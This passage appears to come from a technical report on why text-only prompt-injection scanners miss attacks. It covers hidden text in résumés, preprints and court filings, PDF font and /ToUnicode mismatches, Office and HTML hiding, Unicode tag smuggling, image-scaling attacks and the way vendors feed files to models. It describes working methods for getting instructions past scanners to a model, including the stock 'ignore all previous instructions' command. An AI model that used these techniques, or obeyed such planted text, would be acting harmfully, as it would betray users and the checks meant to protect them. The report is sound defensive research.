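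Neither result measures how well the detectors find instructions. If the 100 manipulated résumés had the same mix of manipulations as the rest of the dataset, only about ten contained an instruction. PromptGuard caught five résumés and PromptArmor seven, so each may have caught half or more of the instructions. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for résumés with instructions, and ten would be too few for a reliable estimate.

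Hidden keywords would be a problem even for a strong classifier. An honest programmer and a dishonest one can both have the words "Python, Java, SQL" in their extracted text, and no text-only method can tell from those words alone which of them made the words invisible. This supports the argument about flattening better than anything in CrackedPDFs, but it applies to concealed claims, not to instructions. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models were used for screening, probably to fool older software that matched CVs to job advertisements.

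The test is also biased toward hidden text. Zhang and colleagues took the 100 manipulated résumés from those that two of their detectors had both flagged, and confirmed them by hand. Both detectors look for text that is invisible on the page, so the sample left out instructions in plain view, which a text-only scanner can read as easily as hidden ones.

### Manuscripts and court filings

The instructions found in research papers are cruder than those in CrackedPDFs. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a July 2025 audit that found 18 preprints on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, with hidden text asking AI reviewers for favourable treatment. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists the wording. At least 12 of the papers used the stock command to ignore all previous instructions, so a single rule would have caught all 12. Seven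 of those had an identical two-sentence prompt.

Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without giving it instructions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. A scanner has nothing to flag in such a paper, and it isn't clear that it should, since authors have always tried to write persuasively.

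Brazilian courts offer the most evidence from automatic screening. Galileu, an AI system that helps the country's labour courts draft decisions, caught the white-on-white sentence for which two lawyers were fined in May 2026. It raised an alert and blocked the suspect content, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*. The lawyers deny trying to manipulate the ruling and say in VEJA's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* that the text was meant to protect their client from errors by the AI tool.

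Galileu may not have caught the hidden command from text alone. Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reports that it identified white text on a white background, which suggests it had access to the formatting. Still, the hidden sentence addressed artificial intelligence by name and told it to disregard other commands, so a competent text scanner would have had a good chance of catching it.

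Other Brazilian courts have also found hidden commands in filings. *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF* (Bernardes, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court's security system flagged one in the header of a criminal defence filing, and that the lawyer was fined 5,000 reais. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reports that the Superior Court of Justice scanned nearly six million filings. The software flagged 116, and people confirmed hidden commands in 40. If the other 76 were all false alarms, about a third of the flags were correct, and 116 flags is a manageable number for a court of that size to review.

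The court in the Connecticut case found the hidden text without a scanner. It doesn't use AI to process filings, and Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, quotes its explanation that two documents "seemed to have extra 'white space'" compared with the claimant's others. The judge denied the claimant's motion after reading a printed copy, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. He noticed the passage on the printout itself, according to a second Mondaq article. The clue was in the layout, which a plain-text extractor would have discarded. But the hidden text also referred repeatedly to review by an AI model, so a simple rule applied to the extracted words could have caught it too.

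### Attacks that nobody counts

We can't calculate a scanner's recall from any of these cases, because nobody knows how many attacks it missed. The Superior Court of Justice found 40 filings with hidden commands. Its recall would be 80% if it missed ten others, but only about 9% if it missed 400.

The court's software may have missed some hidden commands. In May 2026, before Bonin's report, a group of lawyers alerted the court to signs of hidden commands in 11 cases it had already decided, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026). The court replied that it had already identified such filings and that its AI system had safeguards against them. GZH's article doesn't establish whether the software had flagged those 11 cases.

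Known cases also tend to be the obvious ones. Smith warns that a crude command may be caught while a competent one gives no visible sign. Mondaq describes a subtler attack that security researchers demonstrated in December 2025 on Vincent, a legal AI assistant. They disguised the planted text as a witness quotation, and when the assistant reproduced it, a fake login page appeared. The vendor fixed the flaw, which is publicly known because the researchers disclosed it, something a criminal would have had no reason to do.

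Zhang and colleagues tried harder than most to estimate what their detectors had missed. They checked by hand 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had passed, and found no hidden injections. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a clean sample of 100 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3%. That would be around 1,800 of the 61,151 résumés, about twice the 878 that at least one detector flagged.

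The overlap between the two detectors gives a more optimistic estimate. After the manual checks, about 517 of the manipulated résumés had been flagged by both, 166 by one alone and 41 by the other alone. If the detectors made their mistakes independently, both would have missed about 166 × 41 / 517, or 13 résumés. But both used GPT-5 and looked for text that is invisible on the page, so they would often miss the same manipulations, and the true number is probably higher.

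For the same reason, their figure of 1% is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound because the scanner must have missed some injections, but they also estimate that only 86.1% of the flags were correct, which would reduce the 2,030 flagged résumés to about 1,750. In the longer-running dataset, the rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants had become more cautious, but the measured rate would also have fallen if applicants had found better ways to hide text.

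A company can measure its own scanner more directly by planting test documents among its real uploads and counting how many the scanner flags. This gives a true recall figure, but only for the kinds of attack its testers thought to include.

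## How can extracted text differ from the page a person sees?

A PDF contains one set of data for drawing characters and another for converting them back into text, and the format doesn't require the two to match. A valid PDF can therefore show an "R" that extracts as an "A". It can also contain a paragraph that no viewer displays. Office files and web pages allow similar mismatches between the extracted text and the visible page. Many of these mismatches add or alter text in the scanner's input, but some leave out text that a person can see.

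### Drawing a character and recovering it

A PDF page is a series of drawing commands called a content stream. To display a word, the stream gives a font, a position and a number, called a character code, for each character. The font contains a shape, or glyph, for each code, and the viewer paints that shape on the page. The viewer can do this even if the file doesn't record which letter the shape represents.

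An extractor has to return actual letters, so it converts each code into Unicode, the standard that gives every character its own number. Liu and Ming describe the order in which it looks for the answer:

1. If the font has a /ToUnicode table, the extractor uses the character that the table lists for the code.
2. If there is no table, the extractor uses the font's /Encoding entry to find the glyph's name, then looks up the name in a standard list. A glyph named "comma" becomes a comma.
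3. If the font has no encoding information either, the extractor treats the code itself as a Unicode number.

In a simple font, code 82 draws an "R" and all three steps return "R", because the table lists "R", the glyph's name is "R", and 82 is the Unicode number for "R". But many PDFs contain fonts with arbitrary codes, for which the last step would return nonsense. The PDF standard introduced /ToUnicode so that people could still search these documents and use them with accessibility software.

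The extractor doesn't compare the table with the glyphs, so a table can list any text for any shape. Liu and Ming don't consider this a defect in the standard, which predates language models and stores text separately for good reasons. The problem arises when an application treats the extracted text as a faithful copy of the page.

They define faithfulness as soundness and completeness. For a document D and an extractor e, V(D) is the set of claims visible on the page, and Xₑ(D) is the set of claims in the extracted text. Soundness requires that no material claim in Xₑ(D) contradicts V(D) or is absent from it. Completeness requires Xₑ(D) to include every claim in V(D) whose absence would change the result of the task. The white sentence in the supplier contract violates soundness. A price clause inside a picture violates completeness if the extractor has no OCR.

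### Replaced, hidden, reordered and misread text

Liu and Ming divide their 25 extraction gaps into four families. Three of the gaps are semantic overrides, which change the extracted text but leave the visible page the same. The first changes a font's /ToUnicode entry so that a code drawn as "R" is extracted as "A" wherever the document uses that code in that font. The second uses /ActualText, an attribute that attaches substitute text to part of a page for accessibility and copying. In Liu and Ming's example, the page shows "SAFE" but the extracted text is "FRAUD". The third applies /ActualText to individual characters. Any of these could show the buyer a price of €100 and give the scanner €80.

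Eleven gaps involve hidden text, which is in the file but not visible on the page. The most familiar example is white text on a white background. A PDF can also place text beyond the edge of the page, cover it with a picture, make it fully transparent, put it in a layer that is switched off, or set it to a mode in which the viewer paints nothing. OCR software often uses this last mode to add searchable text over a scanned page, so an extractor that discarded all unpainted text would lose the words of many ordinary scans.

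Text can also be hidden by accident. OneOffTech, a software company, gives the example of an image that floats over a paragraph when someone prints a document. The result looks like a layout mistake, but the extractor returns the covered words with the rest of the text.

Extracted text can put words in a different order from the one a person reads. A content stream can draw words in any order, since each has its own position. Liu and Ming's example has three rows and two columns, which a person reads across as A, B, C, D, E, F. The file draws the left column first, so an extractor that follows the file's order returns A, C, E, B, D, F. If a contract listed three fees in the left column and their amounts in the right, the extracted text would contain all three names followed by all three amounts, and a model could match them incorrectly. A fixed rule for ordering the text is hard to write,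 because reading down each column is wrong for a price table but right for a newspaper article.

The other eight gaps arise in font decoding, when the font lacks information that an extractor needs but a viewer can still draw the page. In one file, the font has no /ToUnicode table and its glyph names don't match their shapes. The page shows "ABC", but an extractor that relies on the names returns "CAB". Liu and Ming gave this file to seven PDF loaders for LangChain, a framework for building language-model applications. Three returned "ABC", one returned "CAB", two returned the internal glyph names and one returned nothing. In another file, a missing field makes some extractors read the character codes in pairs, which turns English text into Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

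### How Liu and Ming found the gaps

Liu and Ming searched for these gaps systematically using the Arlington PDF Model, a set of machine-readable tables that describe PDF objects and their rules. A language model went through the tables and suggested places where two PDF programs might behave differently. Liu and Ming treated these suggestions only as hypotheses and turned them into 532 groups of small test files.

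Liu and Ming opened every file with several open-source PDF programs and compared the page images and extracted text. In 154 groups, at least two programs produced different images or text. They focused on the 72 groups where the text differed, because only a difference in the text can change what a text-reading model receives.

Many of the 72 groups had the same underlying cause, so Liu and Ming merged them and built one representative file for each cause. They kept a file only if its visible page was stable, its extracted text differed from the page, and one main mechanism explained the difference. This left the 25 gaps, of which, by their count, 14 have no direct counterpart in earlier research on attacks against models that read PDFs.

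Liu and Ming don't claim that the catalogue is complete. Their filter detected gaps through disagreement between programs, so it could have missed a gap that affected every program in the same way. The count of 25 also depends on how finely they divided the cases. Six of the eight font-decoding gaps differ mainly in which field is missing from a font, so another researcher might have counted them as one.

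### Results on 16 PDF programs

Liu and Ming tested the gaps on 16 programs. For the ten that can both display a page and extract its text, they compared each program's text with its own image of the page, so the mismatches can't come from viewing the file in one program and extracting its text with another. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest, with mismatches on 9 of the 25 gaps. PDFium, the open-source library that displays PDFs in Chrome, had the most, with 22. The others ranged from 11 for Ghostscript to 19 for MuPDF and PDF Expert.

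The remaining six are extraction or conversion tools used to supply text to language models. LlamaParse returned the planted or incorrect text for 10 gaps, OpenDataLoader for 11, PDFMiner and Unstructured for 17 each, Docling for 18 and PyPDF for 20. Software designed for AI applications was sometimes more selective, but none of it was reliable.

The families differed a good deal. The table gives the percentage of tests in which a gap worked, calculated from Liu and Ming's counts:

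| Family | Number of gaps | Ten programs that display and extract | Six extraction tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | 57% | 33% |
| Hidden text | 11 | 84% | 88% |
| Reading order | 3 | 47% | 33% |
| Font decoding | 8 | 44% | 48% |

Hidden text came through most often. All ten programs in the first group returned text that was fully transparent, almost zero in size or squeezed until unreadable, but only three returned text beyond the edge of the page.

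The semantic override methods differed widely in success, which their average obscures. The altered /ToUnicode table worked on seven of the ten programs and all six extraction tools, whereas /ActualText worked on five of the ten programs and none of the extraction tools. /ActualText makes the extracted text differ from the visible page only if a program applies the substitute text, so adding support for this useful accessibility feature can make an extractor more vulnerable.

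A low mismatch count doesn't always mean the extracted text matched the page. Acrobat failed to export any usable text from several of the font-decoding files, and Liu and Ming didn't count these failures among Acrobat's nine mismatches. An extract-then-scan system should treat such pages as unscannable.

Each test file had one page and one gap, so the cause of a mismatch was clear, but the files didn't resemble real contracts. Liu and Ming also inserted the 14 override and hidden-text gaps into an existing PDF without changing the look of its first page. For each gap, at least one of the six extraction tools recovered the planted text. All seven commercial AI services they tested were vulnerable to some of the 25 gaps. The experiments show that these attacks are practical but don't measure how often people use them.

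### Earlier attacks with fonts

Researchers exploited mismatches between displayed and extracted text before people gave PDFs to chatbots. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) used them against plagiarism detectors, search engines and systems that assign academic papers to reviewers. An author could steer a paper to a friendly reviewer, or give copied work a low similarity score, without changing what people saw.

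These services had avoided OCR because it required extra processing. Cost remains a reason to extract text directly. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) estimates that extracting text from an Office document costs roughly a hundredth as much as rendering it and having a vision model read the images.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used malicious fonts to hide prompts in web pages that language models read. Their method changes the shape that the font draws for a character code, so the code for "a", for instance, can display as "b". The codes still give the intended text when extracted, but the reader sees false glyphs. Liu and Ming's /ToUnicode example also makes the extracted text differ from what the reader sees, but there the glyphs are correct and the table is false.

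*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) applied the font method to research papers. A person would see a harmless passage, such as a copyright notice, while a program that copied or parsed it would recover an instruction to the AI reviewer. The preprints caught in 2025 contained simpler hidden text, which a reader could reveal by selecting the blank area. Selecting a disguised copyright notice reveals nothing odd unless the reader pastes the text elsewhere.

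Liu and Ming also cite TRAPDOC, a 2025 attack that inserts "phantom tokens" into documents. Promptfoo's *Phantom Token User Deception* describes such an attack, which alternates invisible pieces of text with the visible text of a PDF. The models tested were GPT-4 and o4-mini, both now old. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) showed that ordinary features of the PDF standard alone can make the extracted text differ arbitrarily from the page.

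A contract author could also use a font to hide a real term from an AI assistant. Tritium's *Noroboto*, a company blog post, tested this on a confidentiality agreement whose obligations extended to "successors and assigns". Some models answered incorrectly when given the Word version and asked whether it contained such an extension, particularly on cheaper platforms. The post doesn't give a systematic error rate, but the example is realistic. A buyer who relied on the assistant could sign without learning about a term printed on the page.

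### Word, Excel and PowerPoint files

A modern Office file is a ZIP archive of smaller files. A Word document, for example, might keep its main text in one file and its footers, footnotes and styles in others. Word combines these files and applies the document's display rules, but an extractor may read only some of the files or ignore some of the rules.

Li tested ten widely used extractors on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files by putting a unique string in each place where a file can store text, then searching each extractor's output for it. Across the three formats, Li found 19 places where at least one extractor returned text that people couldn't see in the normal view, and 12 where at least one dropped text that they could see.

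In Word files, Li found eight places where extractors dropped visible text and four where they exposed unseen text. Python-docx and Unstructured each dropped visible text from six places, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. If the supplier put the planted instruction in a footer, the buyer could read it on every page, but a scanner that got its text from python-docx could not flag it because the instruction would be missing. Footers also commonly contain important information. Li gives the example of an equipment manual whose footer states the maximum safe pressure, which would be missing from the extracted text.

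Word can also hide selected text in its normal view, but python-docx and markitdown, another common extractor, return it as ordinary text. An attacker might need to hide only part of a word. Li put the hidden letters "un" before the visible word "authorized". Extractors that return hidden text and join neighbouring pieces produced "unauthorized". This reverses the meaning of a compliance report, yet a scanner would receive a normal English word in a normal sentence.

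An Excel cell can display something different from the value it stores. Li's test cell contains 1,000,000 but uses a format that displays values in thousands, so a person sees $1,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Beyond the Editing Canvas* that an attacker can also exploit formulas, because a cell can contain both a formula and a saved copy of its last result. Excel recalculated the formula and displayed 57,299, while an extractor without a formula engine returned the false saved result, 92,874.

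PowerPoint has a reading-order problem like the one in PDFs, because each text box has its own position and the format doesn't specify which to read first. Li built a slide from three boxes that read "Contractor indemnifies Client", meaning the contractor covers the client's losses. Extractors that follow the file's order, or sort the boxes strictly by their coordinates, return "Client indemnifies Contractor", which makes the client cover the contractor's losses instead. On a separate four-box test slide, four of the five PowerPoint extractors returned the wrong order.

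*Beyond the Editing Canvas*, by a team that includes Liu and Ming, uses a similar method to their PDF study. The team searched the Office specifications for ways that display and extraction might differ, then confirmed 21 of them with test files. Each of the 13 extraction tools was vulnerable to at least one. Fourteen of the 21 methods worked on at least two-thirds of the tools that could open the relevant file type, and the other seven worked on no more than a third. Those 14 generally stored the false text in ordinary content, which most extractors read. The team excluded white text, tiny text and text under another object from the 21 because it counted these as visual camouflage.

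Blocking all documents with these features would be difficult because many ordinary files contain them. Li examined 2,229 real Office files and found hidden text in 7% of Word documents, footers in 56% and speaker notes in 71% of presentations. In 7% of spreadsheets, at least one displayed value differed materially from the stored one. Blocking Word documents with hidden text would catch some attacks, but would also stop about 700 of every 10,000 ordinary Word documents if a company's files resembled Li's sample.

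The sample came from public sources, including government data portals, so private contracts may differ. For Office files, Li defines "what a person sees" as the normal view in a particular program, because Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently. Speaker notes count as unseen text in a slide show, although anyone editing the presentation can open them.

### Hidden content in web pages

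HTML makes it easy to include text that a browser doesn't show. A page can hide an element, place it outside the visible area or put text in a comment. Thienpreecha and Subramanian note that earlier research found such comments can remain in the raw text that an application gives to a model. A scanner that checks only the extracted text may miss a comment that reaches the model in the original HTML.

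*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through web content, includes a cleaning step that removes or neutralises hidden and off-screen elements while keeping visible text. This can keep hidden text from reaching the model if the application also discards the original page. It doesn't stop an attack that uses a malicious web font, because the disguised text is visible on the page and so isn't removed.

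*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on Word, HTML and PDF files. It tested 19 techniques on five data loaders, which import documents into systems that search a collection and pass relevant text to a model. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. This is an average over the techniques and loaders tested, so the success rate against a particular application may differ.

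Castagnaro and colleagues distinguish between content injection, which adds text that people can't see, and content obfuscation, which makes visible text difficult for software to read. Their code, Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, implements injection with transparent text and text of almost zero size. Its obfuscation methods include invisible characters, look-alike letters, added accents and characters that change text direction. Obfuscation can keep an instruction from matching a scanner's rules, but a model may still interpret it correctly.

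### Invisible and look-alike Unicode characters

Even if the extractor returns every character correctly, a person may not see all of them. Unicode includes zero-width characters, which take up no space, and variation selectors, which change the style of a symbol such as an emoji. It also includes letters from different alphabets that look nearly identical, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", but software treats them as different characters. A phrase list that contains "approve" won't match a copy whose first letter is the Cyrillic one.

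Microsoft (2026) describes ASCII smuggling, a technique that uses a mostly abandoned block of Unicode characters called tags. The block has an invisible counterpart for each ordinary English letter, number and punctuation mark, so an attacker can write a complete instruction that most programs don't display but a language model may decode.

In February 2026, Microsoft found phishing emails about business loans in which senders had inserted one of these invisible characters into words such as "funding" so that filters looking for the normal word wouldn't match it. Microsoft's rule for detecting hidden AI instructions matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day, but the sampled emails contained no such instructions.

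Microsoft's own email protection flagged more than 99% of the messages that used this trick through checks that didn't rely on the invisible tag characters, such as the sender's reputation. A document scanner that receives only text lacks those checks, but it can still treat tag characters as evidence because they seldom appear in ordinary mail. Their main legitimate use is in the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales, and the first version of Microsoft's detection rule also flagged messages containing those emojis.

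Microsoft recommends normalising text before searching it for suspicious words. Normalisation removes invisible characters or converts variants of a character into one standard form. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* uses a common method called NFKC and also strips control characters. NFKC converts full-width Latin letters into ordinary ones, but it leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged because it is a separate letter from the Latin "a". Some zero-width characters are needed to write languages such as Persian correctly, so removing all of them can damage harmless documents.

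Normalisation can also hide an attack from the scanner. If the supplier writes the planted sentence entirely in tag characters and the application strips them before the scan, the scanner receives a harmless contract. This is safe if the model also receives the stripped text, but not if the application sends the model the original file. The scanner should therefore check for suspicious characters before the application strips them, and record any it finds.

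### What a text scan can still catch

Hidden text is often the easiest of these problems for a scanner, because most extractors return it. PyPDF and PDFMiner returned the planted text for all 11 of Liu and Ming's hidden-text gaps, so a scanner using either might have recognised an instruction from its wording.

An extractor that ignores hidden text is therefore not always safer. If the model receives the same extracted text as the scanner, leaving out the hidden sentence protects the model. But if the model receives the original PDF through software that returns hidden text, it gets a sentence that the scanner never checked. The developer has to consider how the model's software handles files when choosing an extractor.

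A semantic override can cause a worse error if the page shows an instruction to the AI system but the extracted text contains an ordinary delivery clause. The scanner would correctly classify the clause as harmless, but a model that read an image of the page would still encounter the instruction. Liu and Ming tested the opposite case, with harmless pages and altered text, but a false /ToUnicode table can produce either mismatch. An employee who looked at the page would probably notice the instruction, so this attack is best suited to uploads that nobody reads first.

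Errors in reading order or font decoding can also garble an instruction before it reaches the scanner. A visible command arranged in columns may come out as a mixture of unrelated phrases, and one in a damaged font may come out as meaningless characters. An operator could send pages with a lot of garbled text for review, but this would miss a well-formed sentence whose words are in the wrong order, as in the indemnity example.

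A false price is even harder to catch, because neither the page nor the extracted text has to contain an instruction. Training the scanner on more prompt injections wouldn't help, since the evidence of deception is the difference between the two.

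## Does the model read the same content that was scanned?

Often it doesn't. Many applications scan extracted text but then give the model the original file, which the vendor's software opens again. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe PDF handling in which the model gets page images along with extracted text. A text-only scan can't check the images, and the vendor's extracted text may differ from the text the scanner checked.

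### The coverage condition

A clean verdict protects the model only if the scanner has checked everything from the document that enters the model's context, which is all the text and images the model can use when it answers.

The model doesn't have to receive everything that was scanned. Scanning a sentence the model never receives may raise a false alarm, but it won't let an attack through.

The wording and order have to match too. If the scanner receives the contract's price as €100 and the model receives it as €80, the scanner hasn't checked the model's version. A document that meets this condition can still be unsafe, because the scanner can misjudge the text it checks.

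Suppose the supplier's contract contains the white sentence and also a second instruction, written inside the picture of the supplier's logo. The scanner's extractor has no OCR, so it returns nothing from the logo. What happens next depends on what the application gives the model:

| What the model gets | White sentence | Instruction in the logo | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the scanned text | Arrives only if the scanner passed it | Never arrives | Yes |
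| Text that the vendor extracts again from the original file | Arrives if the vendor's extractor returns it | Arrives only if the vendor runs OCR | Only if both extractors return the same text |
| Page images | Doesn't arrive, because it doesn't show on the page | Arrives unscanned | No |
| Extracted text and page images | Arrives if the vendor's extractor returns it | Arrives unscanned | No |

Giving the model page images is safer than extracting the text a second time when an attacker hides a sentence in white text, because the model never sees that sentence. Page images are less safe when the attacker puts the attack in a picture. A model that gets both text and images is vulnerable to both methods.

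Superagent's upload example sends the original file to Gemini after the scan. Even if the developer first extracts the text properly with pdf-parse, Google's software may get different text from the same file, so the model may read content that wasn't scanned. The comments in the code treat this as safe because the model gets the same buffer, meaning the same bytes in memory, but reusing the buffer only stops anyone from swapping the file between the scan and the model call.

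Sending a link instead of the file is riskier. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept a link to a PDF and download the file themselves. A supplier that controls the website could give the purchasing department's scanner a harmless contract and give OpenAI or Anthropic a different one.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google send to the model

According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's API extracts a PDF's text, makes page images and gives both to any vision model from GPT-4o onwards. A developer can choose how detailed the images are, but every setting includes the text.

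Word files and presentations reach OpenAI's models as text only, without their embedded pictures or charts. OpenAI advises developers who need the charts to convert the file to PDF first. This is sensible for accuracy, but the scanner then has to cover pictures too, because an instruction inside a picture in a Word contract can reach the model once the application converts the contract to PDF.

For spreadsheets, OpenAI's API reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary. The customer's scanner can't check that summary in advance because the summary doesn't exist until OpenAI processes the file.

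Anthropic's *PDF support* also describes giving Claude an image of each page along with its extracted text. The exception is the Converse interface of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several companies. Converse gives Claude only the extracted text unless the developer turns on citations, which link Claude's answers to passages in the document. A developer who turns them on so that buyers can check a summary also sends Claude every picture in the contract. A text-only scan then no longer meets the coverage condition, though it may have before.

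Gemini 3 models receive both page images and the text embedded in the PDF, according to Google's *Document understanding*. The table in Google's *Media resolution*, which also covers Gemini 4, lists "Native Text" at the low, medium and high settings but not at the default. This may just be an omission, but a developer who relies on the default would have to test whether the model receives the text.

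Google describes the use of embedded text as an update that came with Gemini 3. Superagent's example uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model. A developer who switches to a current model may therefore open a new route for hidden text to enter the context, without changing anything else in the code.

An intermediary can change the input again. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies, passes on at most eight images from a PDF. If the chosen model doesn't accept images, OpenRouter forwards only the parsed text. The instruction in the logo could therefore reach one model but not another, even though the application sent both the same file.

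### Tests on seven commercial services

Liu and Ming measured how often these services give a model text that differs from the page. In March 2026 they tested their 25 extraction gaps on seven services through the vendors' official APIs. They put each gap into a one-page document, then asked the model for a short summary or the answer to a simple question. In one test, the page showed the code LARK-27 but the extracted text read LARK-27XQ9.

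Each test consisted of ten separate calls, and a gap counted as exposed if the planted claim or answer appeared in at least one of them. A summary that only warned about hidden text didn't count. This standard is lenient, but it made little difference. The attack worked at least once in 169 combinations of gap, service and task, and in 161 of those it worked in at least eight of the ten calls.

The services exposed between 12 (Gemini 3) and 21 (GPT-5.4) of the 25 gaps. As a control, Liu and Ming removed the gap from each document and left the visible page and the question unchanged. No model gave the planted claim or answer in 1,260 control runs, so those responses came from the altered text rather than from guessing.

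The count for a model also depended on how the file reached it. For three of the models, the numbers of exposed gaps were:

| Model | Vendor's API | Cloud host | Vendor's web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Azure) | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Bedrock) | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | not tested | 0 |

Four of the gaps disappeared on Azure. Three involved hidden text (off the page, tiny or squashed to zero height) and one involved reading order. Most of the gaps involving altered character tables and damaged fonts remained. Liu and Ming suggest that Azure processes the file differently before the model gets it. A company that tests its pipeline through OpenAI's own API can't assume the results apply to Azure.

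Gemini's web chat exposed no gaps on one-page documents. Liu and Ming then added harmless pages before the page that carried the attack. The chat still exposed no gaps at 40 or 80 pages, but it exposed 21 at 120 pages. This is consistent with the chat reading page images for shorter files and extracted text for longer ones, possibly to save money. Users saw no sign of the change. An attacker could therefore defeat this protection by making the contract longer, and many real contracts with appendices are already that long.

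Running a model on the company's own computers doesn't avoid the problem. Two popular programs, Ollama and LM Studio, put the altered text into the model's context for 16 and 17 of the gaps, respectively. Both programs extract the PDF's text themselves, so the result depends on their extractors, not on the model.

Liu and Ming compared the models' answers with the visible page, so these counts don't measure how often a scanner would fail. The coverage condition compares the model's input with the scanner's. If both extractors return the same hidden sentence, the scanner has checked it and has a fair chance of catching it.

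The scanner and the model would read different text in the two gaps that use /ActualText, the PDF attribute for substitute text. None of the six extraction tools returned the planted text, but GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 both gave answers based on it. A scanner that used any of those tools would have checked the visible wording while the model read the substitute. An instruction hidden in the same way could therefore have reached the model unscanned, but the planted text contained ordinary claims, so this doesn't show that either model would have obeyed one.

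Some vendors filter hidden text, but the filtering can be partial. Kimi's service removed many standalone hidden paragraphs, yet most of the same hiding methods still worked when the hidden text was only a few characters attached to a visible line, as in the LARK-27 test.

All of this describes the services in spring 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. OpenAI's examples now use GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's settings cover Gemini 4. Liu and Ming also tested a few other versions. GPT-5.5 exposed 18 gaps, three fewer than GPT-5.4, because it no longer returned the three kinds of hidden text that Azure had also stopped. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all exposed the same 15 gaps despite large differences in ability, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily come with safer file handling.

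Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven vendors and say coordination is ongoing. No vendor appears to have announced a fix, and nobody appears to have published a retest on the newest models. The counts have probably changed, but the vendors' current documentation still describes giving models the extracted text.

### Pages without a text layer

A page from an office scanner is usually just an image. Unless OCR software has added a text layer, an extractor that reads only that layer returns nothing, while a model that accepts images can read the whole page. A malicious supplier could print an instruction in ordinary black type, scan the page and insert it into a contract, without using an unusual font or hiding any text.

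Nous Research's *Document Extraction*, the documentation for an AI agent's file reader, warns that image-only pages "silently convert to nothing". The file reader adds a warning if more than 20% of a document's pages, or at least ten pages, yield no text. In one example, it found no text on 198 of 311 pages. The warning is meant to help the agent find missing content, and its thresholds are too loose for security. A 40-page contract with one image-only page (2.5% of the document) would trigger no warning. The file reader also skips the check without notice if Poppler, a separate PDF program, isn't installed.

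A stricter scanner could treat any page without text as unscannable. But this wouldn't catch the instruction in the logo, because the rest of that page contains text. To cover both cases, the operator would have to run OCR on every picture or keep pictures away from the model.

An agent that acts on the warning can create a further problem by turning the missing pages into images and reading them with a vision tool. If the application scanned only the extracted text, this puts unscanned content into the context after the document has passed the scan. The coverage condition has to hold for the whole session, so if the agent can still open the original file, the application needs to scan each additional part the agent reads.

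Text in a picture can change what a model does. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a small experiment that added instructions to pictures of a tiger. All the models could read the words, but only the larger ones, including GPT-4o, followed them correctly. Those models are now old, but Palo Alto Networks still warns that a request a system refuses as text may succeed as an image, and that text-only filters might miss it.

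### Text that appears when an image is resized

Adding OCR may not satisfy the coverage condition either, because the model may receive a smaller copy of the image. Software that shrinks an image calculates each new pixel from several old ones, giving some more weight than others. An attacker who knows the method can make small changes to the pixels with the most weight, so that the full-size image looks ordinary but words appear in the smaller copy.

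Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this on several Google products and on Genspark, another AI service. In one attack, a user uploaded a harmless-looking image to Gemini's command-line tool. The smaller copy contained an instruction that made the tool send the user's calendar data to the attacker. The attack depended on a setting that approved every action without asking the user. In Google's Vertex AI Studio, the screen kept showing the full-size image, so even a careful user would have seen nothing wrong.

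*Chameleon* (2025) automated the search for such images and reports success rates of 87–91%, with about 12 to 16 model calls per attack. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test, which requires the instruction to be missing from the model's response to the original image and present in its response to the resized copy. This rules out instructions that the model could have read in the original.

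Vendors resize the pages and images they receive. Google scales large PDF pages down to at most 3,072 by 3,072 pixels and small ones up to 768 by 768. Stream's *Visual Intelligence in Claude* reports that Claude models from version 4.7 onwards shrink images whose longer side exceeds 2,576 pixels, and that the limit for earlier models was 1,568. An image of an A4 page at 300 dots per inch is about 3,500 pixels tall, so it would exceed all three maximums.

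Trail of Bits used separate image files in its demonstrations. A picture inside a PDF would be harder to exploit because the vendor first renders the whole page at some resolution, and the attacker would have to predict that step as well as the resizing. But the attacker may be able to test attacks on the same service, as *Chameleon* does.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the image that the model will receive. An application could follow the same principle by doing its own shrinking, running OCR on the smaller copy and sending that copy to the model. This works only if the copy is small enough that the vendor doesn't shrink it again.

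### Passing on only the scanned text

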